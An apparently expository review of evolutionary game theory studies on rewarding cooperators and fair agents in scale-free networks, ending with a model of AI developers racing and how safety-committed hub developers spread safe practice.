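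The recommendation of 0.6 is hard to believe. By the estimate above, that threshold covers about four agents, and in one run in sixteen all four would start as defectors and receive nothing. A hub with 84 links, half of them to cooperators, earns 42 if it cooperates and about 76 if it defects, so adding 5 to a cooperating hub's score would rarely decide a contest between hubs. The 2023 paper supports the more pessimistic statement, describing NI as comparatively costly and finding that only extremely large rewards can sway influential agents.

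### Paying only hubs with defecting neighbours

Under the combined scheme, a cooperator must meet both the NEB and NI thresholds. The papers describe the scheme's results only for deterministic imitation, with $c_I$ fixed at 0.05.

In BA networks the combination removed the harmful cycles but also most of the possible benefit. The 2019 plot ranges from 91% to 93%, so the gain is at most two percentage points, or 100 of 5,000 agents, at costs of up to a million. The leaves beside the remaining defectors still don't qualify. The paper reports a marked increase in cooperation at very high rewards, but notes that the influence condition then served no purpose and that NEB alone would have gained more.

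In DMS networks the combined scheme did nearly as well as NEB and cost slightly less. Cooperation also responded more predictably to the threshold and the reward. But the plotted scale only goes up to about 90%, compared with 100% for NEB, and according to the 2019 paper the maximum gains were slightly smaller except at very high rewards. An investor who can accept some defectors might choose the combination because it costs less, but getting everyone to cooperate would probably require paying leaves as well.

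It is unclear how many agents the combined scheme leaves out, because the 2023 paper's "bottom 5%" conflicts with the 2019 definition of influence. The published version adds another definition,

$$x_i = \frac{k_i}{n-1},$$

where $k_i$ is the agent's degree and $n$ the number of agents. The preprint refers only to "degree centrality" and gives no formula. The three descriptions lead to very different schemes in a population of 5,000:

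| Description of $c_I = 0.05$ | Who can qualify |
|---|---|
| 2019: degree divided by the largest degree | About 540 agents, with seven or more links |
| 2023, text: leaves out the bottom 5% | About 4,750 agents |
| 2023, formula: degree divided by $n-1$ | Agents with 250 or more links, usually nobody |

The results fit the 2019 definition best. The scheme cost money and changed the outcome in DMS networks, which it would hardly have done if usually nobody qualified. The threshold must also have excluded most of the population. If 4,750 agents could qualify, the scheme would be almost the same as NEB and should have had similar results, but in BA networks NEB produced between 70% and 100% cooperation, while the combination stayed within two percentage points.

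An investor who took the "bottom 5%" literally would make nearly everyone eligible and bring back the risk of harmful cycles. The correct reading also weakens a general conclusion in both papers, that ignoring poorly connected agents makes intervention unprofitable or futile at any level of clustering, because the combined scheme ignores roughly nine in ten agents and still came close to the results of NEB in DMS networks, at a lower cost.

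Cimpeanu and colleagues recommend the combined scheme for an investor who doesn't know how clustered the network is, because it helps in DMS networks and does no harm in BA networks. The scheme could still waste a lot of money in a BA network, where there is little to gain.

### Stochastic imitation adds risk

In 2019, the researchers expected that some randomness in copying would raise cooperation and make the harmful cycles rarer, or even eliminate them. Their 2023 simulations showed the opposite. Rewards that were too small now reduced cooperation in DMS networks as well as BA networks.

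One possible reason is that a defecting hub now takes many rounds to pick the one cooperating neighbour who earns more than it does. Until then it keeps exploiting its other cooperating neighbours, and the investor may keep paying them. Leaves also become less dependable, because a leaf between a cooperating hub and a defector that earns more than the leaf used to copy whichever of the two earned more, but now copies whichever it happens to pick.

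Cooperation without payments also changed, rising considerably in DMS networks and falling in BA networks. This left more room for rewards to increase cooperation in BA networks. The paper does not explain this reversal, although unreliable leaves could account for some of the fall in BA networks.

POP generally failed to improve on these levels unless the investor paid nearly every cooperator. NI likewise worked only when the threshold was low enough to include poorly connected agents. With 2,000 agents, the largest hub has around 90 links, so a threshold of 0.1 would cover about 130 agents, less than 10% of the population.

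NEB was again the riskiest scheme and potentially the best. When rewards were too small, it harmed cooperation more than POP or NI did, even though the investor needs the most information to use it. With large rewards, it achieved the most cooperation at the lowest cost in both types of network.

Part of this cost advantage comes from the fixed length of the simulations. Once everyone cooperates, an NEB investor with a threshold below 1 automatically stops paying, while a POP investor with a threshold of 1 could spend up to a million over a full run at θ = 1, even if cooperation took over early. An investor who could tell that cooperation had taken over and stop would save much of this money, although under stochastic imitation defection could then spread again from a few remaining defectors.

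### Clustering and the total cost

The 2023 paper compares the cost of cooperation in the two types of network under stochastic imitation. For each minimum level of cooperation, Cimpeanu and colleagues selected the cheapest combination of threshold and reward, ignoring combinations in which nobody was paid. At every level, the cheapest combination cost at least ten times less in DMS networks than in BA networks.

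This comparison favours DMS networks in one respect, because under stochastic imitation they already have more cooperation without payments and so need less improvement to reach a given level. For a modest target, the cheapest DMS setting might be one in which the investor makes trivial payments to a few agents and cooperation would have been high enough without them.

Under deterministic imitation and without payments, DMS networks usually have less cooperation than BA networks, but they were still cheaper to improve. At θ = 5, the highest reward in the DMS plot for POP, 300,000 would pay all 5,000 agents for only 12 of the 75 rounds. The investor's costs stay low because these simulations end payments once everyone cooperates, which happens easily in DMS networks but rarely in BA networks. This stopping rule does not apply under stochastic imitation, where the tenfold difference appeared.

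Neither the higher starting level nor the stopping rule can therefore explain both results, so clustering itself probably saves money. The two types of network have equally many hubs and, according to the 2023 paper, the same correlations between the degrees of neighbouring agents. It is harder to tell how much of the tenfold saving comes from clustering, because the paper does not compare the cost of equal improvements.

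Most real social networks are highly clustered, so the DMS results are more relevant to them, but the authors cite the web as a network with little clustering. They advise investors to learn as much as they can about the network before paying anyone.

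## 2021 to 2023: paying for fairness

Paying hubs achieved little in the Prisoner's Dilemma on BA networks because the hubs already cooperated. It can achieve more when the goal is fair sharing. The cheapest scheme in the published simulations pays fewer than a dozen well-connected agents if the investor tolerates unfair offers from a quarter of the population. When the investor tolerates them from only 1%, the cheapest hub scheme costs 4.5 to ten times as much as NEB.

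### The Ultimatum Game

One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, here set to 1. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, the two players divide the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this will offer next to nothing. In experiments, however, the average offer is usually between 40% and 50%, and responders often reject offers below 20%, as Sinatra, Iranzo and colleagues (2008) note in *The Ultimatum Game in Complex Networks*.

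The incentive studies allow only two offers, a high one (h) and a low one (l). An agent's strategy has two letters, the first for what it offers and the second for the lowest offer it accepts. An HH agent offers h and rejects l, while an HL agent offers h but accepts anything. LH agents offer l but reject it from others, and LL agents offer l and accept it. Neighbours are equally likely to play either role, so the payoff is the average over the two. With h = 0.6 and l = 0.1, the row player earns:

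| | vs HH | vs HL | vs LH | vs LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| HL | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LH | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |
| LL | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Against an HL agent, for example, an LL agent keeps 0.9 as proposer and receives 0.6 as responder, for an average of 0.75. An HH agent rejects the LL agent's offer, so the LL agent averages only 0.3.

HL never earns less than HH, because a responder who rejects an offer always loses something. But LL agents easily exploit HL agents, unlike HH agents. If only HH and LL existed, each would do best against its own kind, making this a coordination game like those in which Riehl and colleagues proved that rewards cannot backfire. The full game has two more strategies, so the theorem does not cover it. Still, HH can defend itself against LL once HH is common, so an investor may be able to pay briefly and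 then stop.

### Proposers, responders or both

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the investor rewards cooperators. Here it has to decide which half of an agent's behaviour to reward. Cimpeanu, Perret and Han (2021), in *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?*, measure fairness as the share of agents who make high offers, HH and HL together, and compare three targets:

- fair proposers (HH and HL)
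- fair responders (HH and LH)
- agents who are both (HH only)

They rank these by how much the investor has to find out, with fair proposers the easiest to identify and HH agents the hardest.

The second target includes LH agents, whose own offers are unfair and who count as failures, but paying them makes sense because strict responders reduce what unfair proposers earn. In the payoff table, an LL agent earns 0.5 from an LL neighbour but only 0.05 from an LH neighbour. The same agent earns 0.75 from an HL neighbour, so an investor who pays HL agents is partly supporting the agents from whom unfair proposers profit.

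### The lattice: a single round of payments

The 2021 study used 10,000 agents on a square lattice for 500 rounds, with h = 0.5, l = 0.1 and stochastic imitation. The investor applied POP or NEB, with thresholds based on the share of agents showing the target behaviour. In each round, agents also switched to a random strategy with a fixed probability, a feature most earlier work had left out. The table gives the lowest total cost for each standard of fairness.

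| Random switching | Fair offers, at least | POP | NEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75% | 530 | 1,395 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 530 | 1,395 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 999 | 1,395 |
| 1% | 75% | 750 | 3,794 |
| 1% | 90% | 1,747 | 4,352 |
| 1% | 99% | 487,514 | 5,957 |
| 20% | 75% | 358,089 | 150,777 |

No scheme reached 90% when agents switched at random 20% of the time. Half of all random switches led to low offers, so a tenth of the population turned unfair in every round whatever the investor did.

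The small POP totals correspond to one or two rounds of spending. The four strategies start out equally common, so about 2,500 agents are HH. Paying each of them 0.4 once costs about 1,000, and the table lists 999. The entries 750 and 1,747 likewise match single payments of 0.3 and 0.7. The threshold in all these cases was 30%, just above the initial HH share of 25%, so the investor paid in the first round and soon stopped. HH then spread without further payments.

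Under POP, HH was the cheapest target every time, partly because HH agents are a quarter of the initial population, while each of the other two target groups is half. A first round of payments to HH therefore costs half as much for the same reward.

Such small rewards work because the strategies initially earn similar payoffs. An agent with four neighbours starts out earning 1.6 on average as HL, 1.5 as HH or LL, and 1.4 as LH, so a reward of 0.1 brings HH level with HL. In the Prisoner's Dilemma on the same lattice, the investor had to pay more than 4.

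Under NEB the cheapest threshold was always 25%, which means paying an agent only if at most one of its four neighbours shares the target behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it was 75%, because a lone defector earns more than any of its cooperating neighbours, so the investor has to support cooperators even when most of their neighbours already cooperate. A lone LL agent among HH agents earns 1 while its neighbours earn 1.75, so it disappears without any payment, and the agents who need help are the isolated fair ones.

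Better information didn't always save money. With little random switching, NEB cost more than POP at every standard. With 1% switching, NEB still cost more at the 75% and 90% standards, but at 99% POP cost about 82 times as much. To hold fairness that high, the POP investor had to pay 0.1 to nearly every agent in nearly every round, for a total of almost 500,000 over 500 rounds. Running this scheme for twice as long would roughly double its cost. Cimpeanu and colleagues argue that run length hardly affects their results, because the last round never accounts for more than 0.2% of total spending, but 0.2% is the share that one round in 500 would have if spending were constant.

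The choice of target mattered less under NEB. At 1% switching, the cheapest schemes paid fair proposers or fair responders instead of HH agents alone, but the differences in cost were so small that another set of runs might reverse them. Paying fair proposers was the least reliable option, and in some runs with low rewards fairness failed to spread at all. With deterministic imitation and no random switching, HH agents were always the cheapest target. Reaching 75% fairness then cost 1,251 under POP and 2,146 under NEB, while reaching 99% cost 5,488 under POP and 2,513 under NEB.

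### Ranking the hubs

All agents on a lattice are equally well connected. In *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness*, Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues (2022) moved the game to BA and DMS networks of 2,000 agents with an average of four links each. They used summed payoffs and stochastic imitation. They set h to 0.6 because fair offers were close to their rarest at that value, although it means a "fair" proposer gives away more than half. They also checked their findings at h = 0.5.

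They added influence-based schemes (NI) with two measures of influence. Degree centrality depends only on an agent's number of links. Eigenvector centrality also takes into account whom the agent is linked to. Each agent's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores,

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij}x_j ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $A$. An agent with a few links to hubs can outrank one with many links to leaves.

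The threshold is also defined differently. In the cooperation studies, $c_I$ was a minimum level of influence. Here it is the fraction of agents the investor selects, starting with the most influential, so a threshold of 0.005 selects the top ten of the 2,000. The investor pays only those of the ten who show the target behaviour. Raising the threshold now selects more agents, and its value directly sets how many.

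### What each standard costs

These are the lowest average totals in BA networks, with the number of agents selected in brackets.

| Scheme (BA) | 75% fair | 90% fair | 99% fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| POP | 168,655 | 176,377 | 293,956 |
| NEB | 112,870 | 112,870 | 112,870 |
| NI, degree | 66,891 (10) | 143,260 (14) | 512,727 (34) |
| NI, eigenvector | 66,252 (6) | 190,862 (6) | 705,906 (34) |

And in DMS networks:

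| Scheme (DMS) | 75% fair | 90% fair | 99% fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| POP | 294,102 | 294,102 | 342,927 |
| NEB | 123,497 | 123,497 | 123,497 |
| NI, degree | 25,173 (8) | 158,095 (8) | 1,260,950 (62) |
| NI, eigenvector | 14,995 (2) | 160,555 (8) | 4,026,960 (354) |

Dividing the cost of the cheaper hub scheme by that of each alternative gives the following ratios.

| Cheapest hub scheme relative to | 75% | 90% | 99% |
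|---|---|---|---|
| NEB, in BA networks | 0.59 | 1.27 | 4.5 |
| POP, in BA networks | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| NEB, in DMS networks | 0.12 | 1.28 | 10.2 |
| POP, in DMS networks | 0.05 | 0.54 | 3.7 |

In a BA network, paying hubs costs 41% less than NEB when the target is 75% fairness, 27% more at 90%, and 4.5 times as much at 99%. The range is wider in DMS networks, from about an eighth of NEB's cost to ten times as much. An investor who can observe only the whole population and each agent's number of links cannot use NEB, but should still choose hubs over POP at 90%.

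Cimpeanu and colleagues write that in DMS networks, unlike BA networks, targeting hubs saves money at all but the strictest standards. But in their own results for the 90% standard, the best hub scheme costs 158,095 and NEB costs 123,497. The gap is more than four times the combined standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise. The claim is true only when hubs are compared with POP, and then it is true of BA networks too. In both types of network, NEB becomes cheaper than hubs at a standard somewhere between 75% and 90%.

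Clustering helped less with fairness than with cooperation, which was at least ten times cheaper to achieve in DMS networks than in BA networks. The cheapest way to reach 90% or 99% fairness costs 9% more in DMS networks. They are cheaper only for the 75% target, where the cheapest scheme costs less than a quarter as much as in BA networks. The paper reports that DMS networks start with more fairness, and calls it paradoxical that full fairness still costs more there.

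The best target varied too. NEB was always cheapest when the investor rewarded fair responders. Rewarding HH alone mostly worked best for hub schemes in BA networks, and rewarding fair proposers for POP in DMS networks. In BA networks, rewarding fair proposers was clearly the most expensive choice when averaged over the different standards. An investor probably has to be strict about a hub's whole behaviour because so many agents copy it, while an LH leaf can help by rejecting a few low offers.

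### Why hubs become expensive

According to the paper, the influence of hubs does not extend far enough towards the leaves. For example, an HH leaf might have two links, one to a fair hub and one to an LL agent with two other LL neighbours. The leaf earns 0.7 and the LL agent earns 1.3. Raising the hub's payoff does not affect the LL agent, which has no link to the hub and no reason to copy the leaf. The leaf, however, may copy the LL agent whenever it picks that neighbour for comparison. A reward of more than 0.6 would make the leaf earn more than the LL agent, but the leaf is far from the top of the ranking.

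To get from 75% to 99% with hub payments, the investor therefore has to select more agents and usually pay each of them more. In BA networks, when ranking agents by degree, the investor goes from paying ten agents 17.78 each to paying 34 agents 31.62 each. By the degree formula for large networks, those 34 agents each have about 18 links or more and together hold only about 16% of all link ends.

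Eigenvector centrality makes this worse. Martin, Zhang and Newman (2014) show in *Localization and centrality in networks* that a large enough hub can attract most of a network's centrality to itself and its neighbours, because these agents raise each other's scores. They expect this in large scale-free networks where the share of agents with $k$ links falls faster than $k^{-5/2}$. BA and DMS networks meet this condition, since the share falls as $k^{-3}$. *Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks* (2015) finds the same concentration numerically. After the first few places, the ranking may therefore favour leaves attached to the biggest hub over well-connected agents elsewhere. That would explain why the DMS investor needs only two agents for 75% fairness but 354 for 99%, a level it reaches with 62 when it ranks by degree.

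Under NEB, by contrast, the reward in BA networks is 56.23, and the total cost of 112,870 covers about 2,000 individual rewards. Roughly 1,000 agents are fair responders at the start, so the total is equivalent to paying all of them for two rounds. The reward is so large because a rewarded leaf has to out-earn unfair hubs. An LL hub with 90 links earns about 36 at the start and 45 once all its neighbours have copied it, both less than the extra 56 the leaf receives. Once fairness takes over, the thresholds are no longer met and spending stops. As with cooperation, a somewhat smaller reward can cost more in total.

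The NEB investor needs up to about 56,000 in the first round, while paying ten hubs 17.78 each costs at most 178 a round. But NI has no stopping rule, and a hub that has become fair keeps qualifying for its reward. Dividing each hub total in the tables by the cost of paying all the selected agents once gives between 315 and 492 rounds. This fits runs of 500 rounds, as on the lattice, much better than the 500,000 the paper states.

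If the runs did last 500 rounds, the ratios depend heavily on that choice. At the 99% standard, hub payments would exceed NEB's total cost after about 105 rounds in BA networks and 47 in DMS networks. At the 75% standard, paying hubs would remain cheaper for about 850 rounds in BA networks and 4,100 in DMS networks, if spending continued at the same average rate and NEB needed no further payments. An investor who could safely stop paying hubs once fairness had spread would spend much less than the tables suggest, but the study did not test this.

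The 75% figure is an average, and individual runs may be far from it. The paper reports that populations tend to polarise, ending up either almost entirely fair or mostly unfair. Consistent with this, NEB's cheapest setting for 75% is also its cheapest for 99%. A hub scheme that reaches 75% on average may therefore fail completely in some runs rather than partly succeed in every run.

### Why hubs matter more for fairness than for cooperation

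In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defecting hub weakens itself when its neighbours copy it. An unfair hub does not, because LL agents earn 0.5 from each other, so it still does well when surrounded by its imitators. A fair hub does equally well among fair neighbours. Hubs of either kind therefore tend to keep high payoffs and spread their strategy.

Sinatra and colleagues had found this in scale-free networks without an investor. When players offered exactly what they would accept, a selfish hub with about nine links could compete with players who divided equally, in a network averaging four links per player. A generous hub with 40 links could offer up to 90%. When offers and acceptance thresholds varied independently, most offers were around 30%. Hubs could prosper with almost any offer, and their neighbours copied it.

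Hubs in BA networks usually come to cooperate without payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they are not guaranteed to be fair, so an investor can change the outcome by rewarding the fair ones. At the start, a fair (HH) hub with 90 links earns about 31.5, while an unfair (LL) hub of the same size earns about 36. A reward of 17.78 more than makes up the difference. It is as much as the hub would earn from 36 more neighbours who all share its strategy, which is enough for a middle-sized fair hub to beat a considerably larger unfair one.

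### Responders who insist on fairness

All of this assumes that agents copy successful neighbours. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes models in which agents instead learn from their own past earnings, and fairness emerges without outside incentives.

People in a laboratory behaved differently again. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, had groups of 24 proposers and 24 responders play the game with no reward for being fair, first with changing partners and then on a fixed network. They identified the six responders in each group who demanded the most and varied their positions in the network. The average offer was highest, at 47.9 out of 100, when these six had seven links each and the other responders had three.

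More than 90% of proposers chose something close to the most profitable offer given what their neighbours had last demanded. If a share $w$ of a proposer's partners reject the low offer, a high offer pays better when

$$w > \frac{h-l}{1-l}.$$

Han and colleagues use h = 0.4 and l = 0.2, so the strict responders' share of the links has to exceed a quarter. The six strict responders held 42 of the 96 links (44%) when they were in the centre, but only 18 (19%) when they were at the edge. With the values from the scale-free simulations, h = 0.6 and l = 0.1, the share would have to exceed five-ninths.

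This supports rewarding strict responders in well-connected positions. Doing so may not cost much, since strict responders on the fixed network earned more than the others. But the three arrangements involved only 144 responders in six groups, and a position with seven links would hardly count as a hub in a scale-free network.

An investor with power over the rules could also change who proposes. Teixeira, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment*, simulated a group version of the game in which one proposer makes an offer to all other members. Giving that role to poorly connected agents raised offers in both BA and DMS networks, and also raised average payoffs. Offers were lower when hubs proposed, but requiring more responders to agree made the drop smaller.

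### Fixing a hub's behaviour

A paid hub can still copy an unfair neighbour. *Pinning control of social fairness in the Ultimatum game* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removed that possibility by making some agents always offer half and accept nothing less. The other agents could make any offer, and copied neighbours with a probability proportional to their payoffs.

On a ring of 1,000 agents with 40 neighbours each, fixing 50 randomly chosen agents as fair always made the whole population fair, and fixing 30 worked about half the time. In BA networks of 1,000 and 10,000 agents, fixing only the largest hub was enough. *Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) also reports that very few fair hubs can make a whole population fair.

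Smaller hubs also worked, but more of them were needed. The number of agents that Zheng and colleagues had to fix fell roughly as $k^{-1.4}$, where $k$ is the number of links each agent had. One agent with 50 links therefore had about the same effect as 25 agents with five links each, although those 25 have two and a half times as many links in total. When Zheng and colleagues fixed 45 agents with two links each, fairness collapsed from time to time, which did not happen when they fixed the largest hub.

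Zheng and colleagues also switched the control on and off. Holding the largest hub to fairness for about 2% of the time, or about 92 rounds in every 4,610, kept average fairness high, although it fluctuated more than with longer control. Fairness decayed slowly enough between periods of control for the next one to restore it. If rewards worked the same way, an NI investor could cut its bill greatly by paying hubs in short bursts, but a reward does not fix a hub's behaviour as firmly as this control did.

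They did not calculate what this would cost. On the ring, the fixed agents earned much less than the others in runs where fairness failed to spread, and an investor might have to make up the difference. When fairness spread, they earned about as much as everyone else and needed no further compensation.

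## 2020 to 2022: safety-committed hubs in a model of the AI race

Zheng and colleagues spread fairness by fixing a hub's behaviour. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, applied the same approach to safety among AI developers. In some of their simulations, committing one developer in 1,000 to safety was usually enough to make the rest act safely. The study, published in a journal in 2022, is the best-known application of hub targeting to AI. It assumes the hubs are committed and does not include the cost of getting them to commit.

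### The race game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, designed the game for two developers who race through $W$ development steps. In each round, each developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs $c$ and moves at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing extra and moves at a higher speed $s$, so a developer that always works unsafely finishes in $W/s$ rounds. The first to finish wins a prize $B$, and the two split it if they tie.

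The two developers also share a market worth $b$ in every round, in proportion to their speeds. With probability $p_{fo}$, the public finds out that an unsafe developer is cutting corners, and that developer sells nothing in that round. A safe rival then takes the whole market. These are the payoffs to the row player in one round:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $\pi_{SS} = \frac{b}{2} - c$ | $\pi_{SU} = (1-p_{fo})\frac{b}{s+1} + p_{fo}b - c$ |
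| Unsafe | $\pi_{US} = (1-p_{fo})\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $\pi_{UU} = (1-p_{fo}^2)\frac{b}{2}$ |

Unsafe work can also end in a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The probability is $p_r$ for a developer that is always unsafe, and half that for one that is unsafe half the time. With the prize and the disaster included, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
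|---|---|---|
| Always safe | $\frac{B}{2W} + \pi_{SS}$ | $\pi_{SU}$ |
| Always unsafe | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \pi_{US}\right)$ | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \pi_{UU}\right)$ |

The prize terms for unsafe developers contain $s$ because these developers collect the prize after fewer rounds.

### Short races

In the early regime, the prize is close and $B/W$ is much larger than $b$. In the late regime, the prize is so far off that the market in each round matters more. The Next Web's *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (2022), an article by three of the researchers, calls early-regime races sprints and late-regime races marathons. Both studies set $c = 1$, $b = 4$ and $B = 10{,}000$, so the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds and 0.01 per round in a race of a million.

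In a short race, the market payoffs are small enough to ignore. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when $\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W}$, which gives

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this to spread. In a large, fully mixed population, it has the advantage over unsafe behaviour if it earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. Safety therefore has to make up for a threefold difference as well as for the difference in speed:

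$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

At $s = 1.5$ the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. The following payoffs for a race of 100 rounds with $p_{fo} = 0.5$ show the three possible situations.

| Disaster risk $p_r$ | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
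| 0.1 | 51 | 68.9 | 1.8 | 136.1 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 38.3 | 1.8 | 75.6 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 15.1 |

At a risk of 0.5, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which safety is the cooperative choice. Above about 0.66, a developer facing a safe rival does better by being safe too, but unsafe behaviour keeps its overall advantage until roughly 0.78 because safe developers get such low payoffs against unsafe rivals. At 0.9, safety spreads without help. At 0.1, unsafe development spreads and also gives everyone a higher payoff, so Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and advise against regulating it.

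That advice depends on their measure of the collective outcome, which counts only the developers' payoffs and so leaves out harm to the public from a disaster. Han and colleagues did test disasters that also destroy some or all of a safe rival's earnings, and the thresholds for short races stayed the same. But a safe developer that has just lost the race to an unsafe one has almost no earnings to destroy.

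The model also averages payoffs per round, which rewards speed. Over a whole race, two safe developers each earn 51 per round for 100 rounds, or 5,100. Without a disaster, two unsafe developers would each earn 76.5 per round for about 67 rounds, which also comes to 5,100. Together, they gain from cutting corners only by finishing sooner, which is valuable if they can start another equally lucrative race straight away. If they can't, safety is the better collective outcome in this example at any disaster risk above zero.

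### Long races

In a long race, speed hardly matters, and safety is the better collective outcome when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{b-2c}{b(1-p_{fo}^2)}.$$

(The network study prints this inequality the wrong way round.) With $p_{fo} = 0.6$, the value in the network simulations of long races, the threshold is about 0.22. The payoffs on either side of it are:

| Disaster risk $p_r$ | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
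|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 2.04 | 0.68 |

Developers now earn more by behaving safely, whichever kind of rival they face, because unsafe developers often lose their customers to safe ones. At a risk of 0.1, this creates the opposite dilemma, in which safety spreads although developers would earn more if they all took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators of long races may need to encourage risk-taking.

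That conclusion requires fairly good detection. If developers are either always safe or always unsafe, the formulas imply that a long race has the usual safety dilemma when $p_{fo}$ is below about 17%. With no detection, unsafe development spreads against the common interest when the risk is between 0.50 and 0.64.

### What hubs change without any intervention

Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 1,000 developers on BA and DMS networks with an average of four links each. Every link is a separate race between two developers, and a developer's payoff is the total from all its races. Developers start out safe or unsafe at random, then revise their behaviour one at a time under the Fermi rule with β = 1. Cimpeanu and colleagues left out one strategy that Han and colleagues had included, which is to play safe first and then repeat the rival's last move. They averaged the results over 25 runs on each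 of ten networks of each type.

On a square lattice, outcomes were almost the same as in a fully mixed population. In short races, scale-free networks made developers safer across much of the dilemma zone, especially when clustering was high. DMS networks did clearly better than BA networks at disaster risks of 0.5 and 0.65. The hubs did not help towards the lower end of the zone, where the paper still recommends regulation. In long races, scale-free networks increased risk-taking where it was collectively better, but occasionally also where it was not.

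The likely reason is that a hub tends to end up surrounded by developers that have copied it. A safe hub then earns the "both safe" payoff on every link, and an unsafe hub earns the "both unsafe" payoff. In the short race at a risk of 0.5, these payoffs are 51 and 38.3, so a safe hub can out-earn an unsafe one that has up to a third more links. The same two payoffs determine which choice is better collectively, which would explain why these networks usually lead developers to that choice. The margins are narrower in long races. At a risk of 0.3, an unsafe hub needs only about 12% more links than a safe one to earn more, so unsafe development can spread from a larger hub even when safety is collectively better.

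When the researchers divided each developer's payoffs by its number of links, nearly all of the network effect disappeared. Developers then behaved much as they did on a lattice, except in part of the late regime, where they acted less safely even though safety would have been better.

The effect therefore requires that a company competing in 60 races can earn about 30 times as much as one competing in two. Each race in the model has its own prize of 10,000, so a hub with 60 links can win 60 prizes. This may suit a firm that sells many separate products, but it does not describe many developers racing for one prize. In that case, Han and colleagues found a wider dilemma zone, which runs from 0.33 to 0.94 with five developers and $s = 1.5$.

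### Converting developers in order of degree

Cimpeanu and colleagues then introduced safety-committed developers, which they call zealots. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026), which studies a different game, defines such agents as players whom others can imitate but who never change their own behaviour. That study chooses them at random, whereas Cimpeanu and colleagues began with the best-connected developer and worked down the ranking to the top 10%.

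A developer counted as a hub if it had at least a third as many links as the most connected developer. The degree formula for large networks gives only about 14 hubs in a network of 1,000 developers whose largest hub has 60 links. The top 10% of developers by number of links includes some with only about seven, so most of the conversions involved developers of medium degree.

| Race | Disaster risk | Better for developers | Effect of committing the best-connected to safety |
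|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | Safe | Safety rises sharply with the hubs, then more slowly, then levels off |
| Short | 0.1 | Unsafe | Risk-taking falls gradually |
| Long | 0.3 | Safe | One developer is usually enough to make everyone safe |
| Long | 0.1 | Unsafe | One developer is usually enough to make everyone safe |

In the short race at a risk of 0.5, the effect was stronger in DMS networks than in BA networks. Before the intervention, hubs in the long races preferred to take risks, even when safety was better for everyone. Committing the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, to safety was enough to reverse this in most runs.

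The payoffs suggest why one safety-committed hub can convert its neighbours in a long race, even if it starts out as the only safe developer. Suppose the hub has 60 neighbours, all unsafe. At a risk of 0.1, it earns 2.04 from each of them, or about 122 in total, because their customers keep switching to it. An unsafe neighbour with one unsafe rival besides the hub earns about 2 in total, so it will almost certainly copy the hub when it compares their payoffs.

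In a short race, the same hub would earn only 1.8 per link, for a total of 108. At a risk of 0.5, a neighbour with one other unsafe rival earns 75.6 from the hub and 38.3 from that rival, for a total of about 114. The neighbour has no reason to copy the hub, which earns less despite having 30 times as many links. The hub becomes worth copying only after it gains some safe neighbours, each of which adds 51 to its score. Committing several hubs to safety lets safe behaviour survive in more places until this happens.

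Safety-committed hubs also do harm when risk-taking is better for the developers. In the long race at a risk of 0.1, each developer earns about 13% less if everyone is safe than if everyone takes risks. In the short race at the same risk, the loss would be about a quarter, but most developers keep taking risks even when a few hubs are committed to safety. The authors suggest that developers who respond to their rivals' behaviour might prevent the harm in long races, but they did not test this on a network.

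### Reversing the order, and adding money

Cimpeanu and colleagues tested whether the early jump in safety came from the committed developers' positions or just from their number. They committed the same top 10% in reverse order, starting with developers of medium degree and ending with the largest hubs. In the short races they tested, safety rose less sharply at the start, so a hub contributes more than a developer of medium degree.

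The test, though, compares equal numbers of developers, while an investor would want to compare equal costs. If getting one hub with 60 links to commit to safety costs as much as getting eight developers with seven links each to do so, the test does not show which is the better purchase.

The researchers also committed 10% of a fully mixed population to safety and found very little effect on everyone else. They thought developers might respond more if their copying depended less strictly on payoff and they sometimes switched strategies at random.

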